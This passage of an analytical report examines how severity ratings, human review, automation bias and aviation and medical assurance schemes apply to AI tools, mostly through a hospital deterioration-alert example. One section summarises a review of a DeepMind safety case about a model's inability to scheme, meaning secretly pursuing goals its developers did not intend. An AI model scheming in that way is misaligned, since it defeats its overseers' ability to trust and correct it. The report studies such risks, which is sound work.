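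The measured share of omissions may be too high, because the grading program often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. But *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. All six language models in that study had higher average harm scores for what they left out than for what they said. GPT-5.2 had the largest relative gap among the models with published averages for both, at 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful statements.

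The list of options is still incomplete. The scoring method counts only recommendations that match a listed option, so it may miss a dangerous one that is not on the list. A hospital could limit severity more firmly by restricting the tool to actions that clinicians have already rated. The hospital could then know the worst possible output, but the tool could no longer suggest anything unusual.

### Small errors and wrong confidence figures

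Rating outputs one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many patients, especially when the errors are in the same direction. Random errors may partly cancel out because some alerts come a little early and others a little late.

Suppose the hospital tool gives its alert half an hour late for every surgical patient who deteriorates, and the delay raises each patient's chance of serious harm by 0.3 percentage points. An assessor would probably call a single late alert minor. Across 1,000 surgical deteriorations, however, the delays would seriously harm three additional patients a year, compared with the two harmed by all of the tool's missed alerts.

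Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an algorithm for managing the health of a large population that used medical spending as a measure of need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Assessors should therefore estimate the total harm over a year, both for all patients and for each group, as well as the harm from a single output.

Assessors can also overlook a wrong confidence figure, because the recommendation beside it may be correct. If the hospital tool shows a 2% risk for patients whose real risk is 10%, nurses may check them less often. Staff would then be more likely to miss a deterioration, so the tool's highest acceptable miss rate would be lower.

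Calibration measures whether confidence figures match how often events happen. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about one in ten should deteriorate. The figures must also discriminate, meaning that patients who deteriorate should generally get higher estimates than those who don't. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a tool that gave everyone a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk.

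Rabanser and colleagues measured both qualities by asking agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of research and reasoning tasks, where some of the newest models were worse. A buyer who sees only a good calibration result therefore cannot assume that the tool's confidence figures will help staff decide which outputs to check.

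### How well raters agree

Severity ratings depend on judgement, so assessors need to know whether another expert would give the same rating. Wu and colleagues reported that their three physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. However, they counted any scores within three neighbouring points on a nine-point scale as agreement, including 7, 8 and 9, which stood for mild, moderate and severe harm. Under a stricter measure, which required at least two identical scores and a third no more than one point away, agreement was 84%.

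The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise, they lowered its rating by one grade. This is a reasonable way to avoid exaggerating the danger when comparing AI systems, but a hospital choosing an assurance level has more reason to investigate any harm that even one expert considers severe.

Raters should judge severity without knowing how common an error is. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, two radiologists and a trainee rated the severity of every wrong option in 169 multiple-choice questions. They did not know which options the AI models had chosen or how often, so a mistake could not get a lower rating just because it was rare.

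In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, one nurse rated the severity of errors in a set of five questions and answers. The researchers called this assessment preliminary, and they could not measure agreement between raters because there was only one.

### Military severity grades applied to an AI agent

The US military's standard MIL-STD-882E grades severity as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts these grades to sort the failures of an AI agent that checks company accounts. In its version, a critical failure produces materially incorrect results or misses significant findings, while a marginal failure produces results that are worse but still usable.

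The researchers created documents for 120 fictional companies and ran the agent once on each company's error-free set. They then planted one error, such as a wrong total, in the sets for 100 of the companies and ran the agent on those, for a total of 220 runs. The agent had two known faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and its cross-checking step received no other documents for comparison. It found none of the 100 planted errors.

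Separate monitoring software checked the agent's records for signs of trouble. It produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 were rated marginal and 243 critical. None were rated catastrophic or negligible. The researchers' system sent only the critical findings to people, which reduced the number to review by 98%.

However, 220 of the 243 critical findings came from a mistake in the test setup. The setup counted hidden computer files as company documents, so the monitor reported missing documents in every run. Only the other 23 concerned the agent itself.

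Preset rules assigned the grades, so there was no agreement between human raters to measure. Rules give consistent grades, but those grades can still be wrong. The monitor that detected the invoice fault graded all of its findings as marginal, even though the researchers concluded that such faults had hidden the planted errors. The researchers define a failure that misses significant findings as critical.

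The rule had graded the immediate symptom, a badly read document, without tracing it to the missed accounting errors. Boston and colleagues recognised that the fault needed fixing first, but the grade alone would have sent it to automatic tracking. The study covered one unfinished agent and used invented documents, so its numbers are weak evidence about other agents, but it does show that a standard set of grades cannot replace the tracing step.

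### A safety case without a severity rating

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case had no analysis of criticality, which combines severity, exposure and controllability, the three factors carmakers use. Without this analysis, readers could not judge how strong the evidence needed to be.

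The safety case also did not define the "internal deployment" it covered, which could mean use within the laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nor did it define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They rated the severity as high, the exposure as substantial and the controllability as uncertain. They wrote that a comparable rating in aviation or car making would require the strictest assurance.

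The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to approve the model or published it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. They also said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to one company.

A Google DeepMind paper reserved the term "severe" for incidents that significantly harm humanity and excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes. By that definition, a patient's death after a missed alert would not be severe. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model therefore cannot rely on the maker's assurance that the model will not cause severe harm. The hospital has to define the harms that matter on its wards and rate them for its own use of the model.

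## How far human review can lower the level

Most safety schemes require less verification of software that advises a person than of software that acts on its own, because the person may catch a wrong output before it harms anyone. The harm formula for the hospital tool already accounts for this by assuming that staff overlook only 20% of the deteriorations the tool misses. The main military and medical schemes base the reduction on the software's role, not on how many of its errors people actually catch.

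### Severity and control in the US military standard

Under the 2012 text of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers rate software by the severity of the accident it could contribute to and by its control category, which describes how much control the software has over hazardous equipment. The control category replaces a failure probability. Together, the two ratings give an index from 1 to 5, with 1 the strictest.

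| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured chance for anyone to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
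| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

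At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

Influential software that could contribute to a death is therefore at index 3, two steps below autonomous software that could do the same. It needs the same in-depth testing, but nobody has to analyse its design or code. If the programme skips the required work, it must record a high risk at index 1 but only a medium risk at index 3. The users' representative must formally agree to serious and high risks, but not to medium ones.

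Lowering the level because a human reviews the output removes the checks that reveal least about a learned model, since analysing a neural network's code reveals little about its answers. It also gives developers a strong reason to describe an AI function as advisory, because they probably could not complete the checks required at the strictest index on a trained model.

The hospital tool does not fit the definition of influential, even though staff make the decision, because a deteriorating patient needs somebody to act. Category 2 includes displays that require immediate action, where a failure or delay would let the accident happen. A missed alert fits this description fairly well, although the definition refers to a predetermined action and ward staff choose theirs. Because the patient could die, the tool would then be at index 1, the same as autonomous software.

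The hospital could argue for category 3, which would give index 2, if nurses' routine checks and other safeguards worked as independent backups. But the nurses' checks are not independent of the tool if nurses check less often because they trust it.

The Department of Defense ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out comes first, warning devices come fourth, and procedures and training come last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone if the harm could be catastrophic or critical. An instruction to check the tool's output is a procedure, so it should not be a hospital's only protection against a death.

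A 2023 briefing hosted by the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. The standard's control categories were still in use in May 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for one of its test organisations, relabelled them A to E.

### The international table for medical software

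The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a similar table in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), and the FDA still refers developers to it. The table assigns software a category from I to IV (the highest) based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's information.

| Patient's condition | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives care | Information that informs care |
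|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information is in the "treat or diagnose" column if staff use it to take immediate or near-term action. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, or helps staff identify early signs of a disease. It "informs" care if it adds to what a clinician knows without leading to immediate or near-term action.

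A patient who may die within 12 hours is in a critical condition, so the hospital tool could be in category II, III or IV. The tool looks for early signs of deterioration, which suggests category III. If the maker described the alerts as background information, the category would fall to II, although the model would still miss the same patients. A regulator therefore has to look at both how the maker describes the alerts and how staff use them.

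### The FDA's test of independent review

US law has an all-or-nothing test for decision-support software. As Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain, software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals, or patterns from devices that take repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
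3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also show the professional any relevant gaps, such as a missing test result.

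The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and no longer considers whether a decision is time-critical when applying the third criterion, though it still does when applying the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concluded that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed, and added that the FDA had still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

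The FDA's examples narrow the uncertainty a little. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that uses routine facts, such as smoking and blood pressure, to predict a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke. It will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Its list of devices also includes software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. The hospital tool would almost certainly count as a device too.

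Software can fail to qualify for the exemption even when the doctor has enough time to review its output. In another example, software lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram, and the doctor has time to study them. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, what influenced its recommendation, or whether the maker tested it on separate data.

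The FDA's concern about urgent decisions is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). The agency argues that urgency makes both errors more likely. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from another law firm, objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one source, from 2004.

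### Whether people catch the errors

Other research supports the FDA's concern. Errors of omission matter most for the hospital tool, because a missed deterioration gives staff no output to check. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this kind of error with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. Nurses know their work better than students know a flight simulator, so the increase on a ward could be smaller.

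Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

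In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if the model also showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced it. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The clinicians were still right about 62% of the time, so they had not accepted everything the biased model predicted.

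*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that found a similar effect among 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with planted errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This average probably understates the loss on the three cases with planted errors, since the second group's other recommendations had none.

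These experiments used simulations, written cases or selected images. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe real visits to Kenyan clinics, where clinicians kept 42% of a language model's harmful recommendations out of the final notes. This figure may underestimate how well they reviewed the advice, because some might have written the same harmful recommendations without the model. It also covers only errors of commission, not recommendations the model should have made but omitted.

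*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. Human review is therefore most promising where the reviewer is better at the task than the tool. This is least likely for tools that hospitals buy to notice things staff miss.

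### The hospital's limit when staff rely on the tool

The experiments suggest that people notice less once they expect the software to warn them, so an estimate of the staff's catch rate from the years before the hospital had the tool would probably be too high.

Suppose that relying on the tool raises the share of its misses that staff overlook from 20% to 50%. With the same safety target (1 in 1,000) and the same 10% chance of serious harm from a delay, the highest acceptable miss rate is now:

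0.001 ÷ (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%

The limit was 5% before, so the same safety target now requires a tool that misses fewer than half as many patients. The assumed 50% is not extreme, given Skitka's 41% for omissions and the 58% of harmful recommendations that reached the notes in Kenya.

| Share of the tool's misses that staff overlook | Highest acceptable miss rate | Patients seriously harmed a year if the tool misses 1% |
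|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2 |
| 50% | 2% | 5 |
| 100% | 1% | 10 |

If staff noticed half of the deteriorations the tool missed, its 1% miss rate would comfortably meet the target on average. If they noticed none, it would only just meet the target, and the rate of serious harm among surgical patients, already slightly over the limit, would rise to 2.75 per 1,000 deteriorations.

Staff who catch 80% of the tool's misses reduce the harm by a factor of five, and staff who catch half reduce it by a factor of two. A reviewer would have to catch 90% of errors to justify lowering the requirement by one safety integrity level, which is a tenfold difference, and 99% to justify lowering it by one step in aviation's probability limits, which is a hundredfold difference. The indices in MIL-STD-882E have no failure rates attached, so nobody can calculate what catch rate would justify its two-step reduction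 for influential software.

Automation bias is rarely a good reason to reject an accurate tool. If staff also overlooked 20% of all deteriorations before the hospital had the tool, they overlooked 2,000 a year. If the tool misses 1%, or 100 a year, and staff overlook half of those, only 50 go unnoticed, provided staff respond to every alert. The tool would have to miss 40% of deteriorations before as many went unnoticed as without it. The hospital can therefore benefit greatly from the tool and still have little reason to verify it less thoroughly.

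### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

In military targeting, a wrong output can kill people within hours, and reviewers may have to check many outputs a day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the US military's use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the tempo was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

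A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check can take longer than that because many people can work at once. If a careful check took one person an hour, about 42 people would have to be checking targets at any moment. At 5,000 targets a day, a figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about the programme, it would take about 208. Careful review at this speed is possible in principle, but only if the military increases the number of qualified reviewers along with the number of targets.

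Supporters of such tools argue that they improve human judgement. In a 2023 statement quoted by Probasco and colleagues, the US Department of Defense promised that AI would help leaders "make better decisions faster". Other supporters hope that AI can counteract human biases and find information that people would miss in large volumes of data. These are serious advantages, since an analyst who lacks information can also choose the wrong target. A person still formally authorises the use of force.

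Critics doubt that this authorisation provides much protection. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has already shaped the decision before a person reviews it. In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst can reject a target but, under time pressure, may struggle to verify the information behind it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that precise coordinates and articulate recommendations will make operators too deferential. They infer this from research on other tasks, and it does not show how many wrong targets reviewers approved in Iran.

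The chance of an error also grows with the number of outputs behind a decision. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a visual inspection system that is right about 95% of individual images. If it examines 30 images of one item and its errors are independent, there is a 78.5% chance that at least one result is wrong. A commander who approves a plan based on 30 such outputs would face the same odds, and could miss an error by checking only the final recommendation.

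US policy lets human review lower the assurance level for these tools further than MIL-STD-882E does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to extend it to those systems and require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

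### When review earns credit

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. Qualification is the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The agency also warned that merely having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

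Full verification is realistic for some tools. If an AI tool drafts a maintenance schedule, an engineer can check every entry against the manual before anyone uses it. At the hospital, staff can check every alert, but full verification would also require checking every score that did not trigger one. With 200,000 admissions a year and 46 scores per stay, as in the test of the real tool, the tool would produce 9.2 million scores a year. Spending one minute on each would take about 153,000 hours, roughly the working time of 85 full-time employees, so the hospital can claim only partial credit for human review.

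Human review can lower the assurance level only if reviewers have enough time to reach their own conclusion and still act on it. A nurse who receives an alert ten minutes before a cardiac arrest has time to respond to it but not to review it. Reviewers must also have enough time during the busiest hours, when a nurse may have several alerts to deal with.

Reviewers also need information that does not come from the tool. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father, then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother, apparently because it had learned from many versions of a similar riddle. The mistake is obvious, but only to someone who has read the question. Similarly, a nurse who reads only the tool's summary will probably repeat its error, but may notice what it missed by examining the patient.

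Credit for human review should depend on how many errors people catch while using the tool. Probasco and colleagues recommend judging the person and the machine as a single system. The hospital could examine the records of every patient who deteriorated without an alert and count how often staff had already called for help. To test whether staff catch errors in written summaries, it could plant mistakes in simulated records, since planting them in real ones would endanger patients.

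The tool misses about 100 deteriorations a year, so even a full year of records leaves some uncertainty. If staff noticed 80 of them, the true share they overlook could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. A cautious hospital would use 29%, which lowers the highest acceptable miss rate from 5% to about 3.4%. It would also have to repeat the count, because staff may check less as they come to trust the tool. Until the first count, the safe assumption is that staff catch nothing, which keeps the limit at 1%.

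## Assurance levels written for machine learning

After a hospital has rated the severity of a missed deterioration and counted how many misses its staff catch, it still has to decide which checks the tool must pass. Conventional checks don't work well for a learned model, because developers cannot trace its parameters to requirements and learn little from measuring code coverage. Regulators and standards committees, mostly in aviation, have therefore begun to write new checks. These bodies generally still use severity to choose the assurance level, but they ask for different evidence.

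### EASA's two scales

The most detailed scheme comes from EASA. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, lists more than 120 objectives for machine learning. EASA wrote the paper, which is not law, to show companies what its later binding rules were likely to require.

The scheme rates each system on two scales. One is the AI Level, which describes how a person and the system share authority:

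- At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person either monitors it from a distance or has no part in its decisions.

The other scale, the assurance level, depends on severity, as it does for conventional software. Aircraft software keeps its existing levels, and air traffic control has equivalent levels with different names.

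The hospital tool would be at AI Level 1 because staff make every decision, but this would not lower its assurance level. EASA treats the two scales as largely independent and notes that a system can be safety-critical even at the lowest AI Level. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, gives a more lenient index to software that only informs a person's decision. In EASA's scheme, human review can affect the assurance level only through the hazard assessment, as it did for Pai's sign detector.

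The concept paper's proportionality tables show how the objectives vary with assurance level and AI Level. Depending on the assurance level, applicants must meet an objective and have this independently verified, must meet it without independent verification, or may choose whether to meet it. Higher AI Levels add objectives, many of them about how people and the system work together.

EASA also expects some requirements to become stricter as the assurance level rises. At high levels, developers must keep the test data strictly separate from the training data, while at low levels EASA may accept some overlap. Suppose the hospital tested its tool on 1,000 deteriorations, and 200 of them had also been in the training data. If the tool caught all 200 but missed 40 of the other 800, its measured miss rate would be 4%, although its miss rate for new patients was 5%.

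### What learning assurance requires

EASA calls the new kind of evidence "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, much as they would for errors in the code of conventional software. They must also show that the model reaches a specified level of performance, works on data not used in its development and performs reliably in difficult conditions.

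Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws machine learning development as a W, which is two Vs in sequence. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into software for the equipment it will run on and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

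Developers start by defining the operational design domain, which lists the conditions the model must handle and the allowed range of each. For the hospital tool, the domain might cover adults on certain types of ward where nurses record observations at least every six hours. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's work, explains that the domain substitutes for traceability. Although developers cannot match an output to a written rule, they can show that it occurred under conditions they planned for.

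The objectives for a model within this domain include the following:

- The data must be complete and representative, and developers must know where it came from.
- Developers must give a generalisation bound, which is a calculated limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. For example, they might show with 95% confidence that a tool that missed 1% of cases in development would miss no more than 3% of new ones.
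- The model must be stable across the whole domain, so that a tiny change in a patient's record does not cause a large change in the estimated risk.
- The system must be able to detect inputs from outside the domain and outputs with too little confidence.

If developers cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the model's outputs, they can add another layer of protection, such as a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a suspicious output. EASA does not accept such a layer as a substitute for the safety assessment.

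Some of this evidence is very hard to produce. EASA wants developers to show that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking how much data each box contains. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that this is difficult for complex systems because they have many dimensions to divide. If the hospital tool used ten measurements and developers split each into five ranges, there would be 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, boxes. Even if each of a year's 10,000 deteriorations fell in a different box, they would cover only about 0.1% of the boxes. Developers could exclude combinations that never occur in a living patient, but every extra measurement would multiply the remaining boxes by five.

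*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that testing alone cannot close this gap, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. An early verification program, Reluplex, proved ten properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Developers of the hospital tool might try to prove that a lower oxygen reading never reduces the estimated risk. A proof would rule out one dangerous kind of error, but it would not establish how many deteriorations the tool misses.

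EASA sets the objectives without prescribing how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an American report, also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

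### The limit on severity

EASA acknowledges that it has little operational experience with its guidance, and that there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It has therefore limited the severity of the failures that a learned component may cause.

SAE International and EUROCAE have taken the same approach in a joint industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A committee has worked on it since 2019. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on computing hardware for machine learning, the industry expects regulators to accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

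The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The most detailed public description is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about the seventh draft. The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments, so the final text may differ from that draft.

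The draft standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. It leaves out information security and human factors. Engineers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessed level is above Level C.

The table compares the draft's limits with those in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper.

| Aircraft level | Equivalent air traffic level | EASA: model trained on labelled data | EASA: model trained on unlabelled data | Draft standard: labelled data only |
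|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SWAL 1 | No | No | No |
| B | None | No | No | No |
| C | SWAL 2 | On aircraft only | No | Yes |
| None | SWAL 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | SWAL 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two documents set different limits for air traffic control. The draft standard allows learned models at SWAL 2, but EASA's paper does not, so a company could follow the standard and still exceed EASA's limit. In a conventional system, designers can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent component does the same job. EASA's paper does not allow this reduction for parts of a learned component.

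These limits would exclude the hospital tool. A missed deterioration can kill a patient, and aviation rates a failure that could kill a few people as hazardous, which requires Level B. That severity would put the tool over the limit whether it missed 1% of deteriorations or 0.01%.

In the presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE also describe safety in machine learning as reaching performance thresholds and accepting some errors. But they treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". These ideas are compatible on the day of approval, when a model that misses 1% of cases counts as correct if the threshold is 1%. A change in the mix of patients can later raise the model's error rate above that threshold, so its qualification holds only for a particular mix.

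### EASA's proposed rules on change

In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a first step towards turning its concept paper into rules. EASA wants the proposal to support the use of AI under the EU's AI Act while keeping aviation as safe as it is now. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

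The proposal initially limits severity and excludes safety-related models that keep learning in use. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that makers must train models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process. Operators must define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations while the system is in service.

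Under Issue 02, applicants must decide in advance which values to track, how often to evaluate them and what thresholds to apply, so that they notice if their design assumptions stop being true. This is a considerable improvement on rules that require a new check only after somebody changes the software.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would like stricter limits. It told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach their outputs. This requirement protects the crew's ability to question the system, but if interpreted strictly, it would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed.

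EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds AI Level 3 and extends the guidance to models that learn by trial and error and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Issue 03 also admits off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on severity. In Issue 02, EASA had already asked developers to identify and deactivate the functions of an off-the-shelf model that they did not need. Developers can do this for a model that recognises runways, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose language model can do.

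The essay also describes a new idea called net safety benefit. Certifiers traditionally consider the harm a system could cause when it fails, and give no credit for accidents it prevents. Under Issue 03, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could have its required level lowered by one step. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

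One step would move the hospital tool from Level B to Level C, the highest level EASA accepts on an aircraft. The case for this move is strong. If staff used to overlook 2,000 deteriorations a year and now overlook 50, and a delay seriously harms 10% of those patients, the tool prevents 195 cases of serious harm a year. However, the hospital would need good evidence of this benefit before reducing the checks that supply that evidence. EASA's suggested "shadow operations" could help. The tool would produce outputs on real cases while staff worked without them, and the hospital could then count the deteriorations that the tool flagged and staff missed. It would also have to confirm later that the benefit had lasted.

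### Where the AI sits in the system

A scheme from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, depends more on how engineers connect the AI to the rest of the system. Their technical report TR 5469, published in 2024, rates an AI component in two ways. The usage level describes the component's role and runs from A1, where AI makes automated decisions in a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The technology class describes whether developers can apply existing safety standards to the component fully (Class I), partly (Class II), or not at all (Class III).

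*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to a decision-support tool for ship refuelling. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, existing sensors show operators only the present concentration. The tool estimates how fast the gas is escaping and forecasts where it will spread, on a map with confidence bounds. Operators can then act early and avoid an expensive, disruptive emergency shutdown.

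The researchers placed the tool at usage level D because a conventional controller, separate from the AI, shuts the system down automatically when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. The shutdown still works if the forecast is wrong or an operator trusts it too much. The classification therefore depends on a physical arrangement that an inspector can check, rather than on the operator noticing an error.

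The AI and the shutdown controller can use the same sensors, which weakens their separation. A sensor that read too low could cause errors in both. The AI would not have caused that failure, but its forecast could not serve as an independent warning.

Usage level D also does not indicate whether the forecasts are accurate. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts separately and found that the average error in predicted concentration was less than twice the sensors' margin of error. The test data came from an open-ended laboratory channel because no public data existed for a ship's enclosed tank space.

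The hospital could try to copy this arrangement with a simple, separate alarm that sounds whenever a patient's oxygen falls below a fixed limit. The AI tool would give earlier warnings, and the alarm would catch some of the patients it missed. But a nurse would still have to respond to the alarm, and some patients would already have been harmed by the time it sounded. The AI tool would probably not qualify for level D, because a missed warning could still affect whether a patient received help in time.

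TR 5469 permits models at level D to update themselves while in use, which EASA's proposal forbids for safety-related systems. Permitting this is reasonable if the model is completely separated from the shutdown, because a bad update then cannot disable the shutdown, though it could still make the forecasts worse. Flehmig and colleagues left updating out of their design. They describe TR 5469 as an initial guide with gaps, and its planned successor, TS 22440, as a committee draft.

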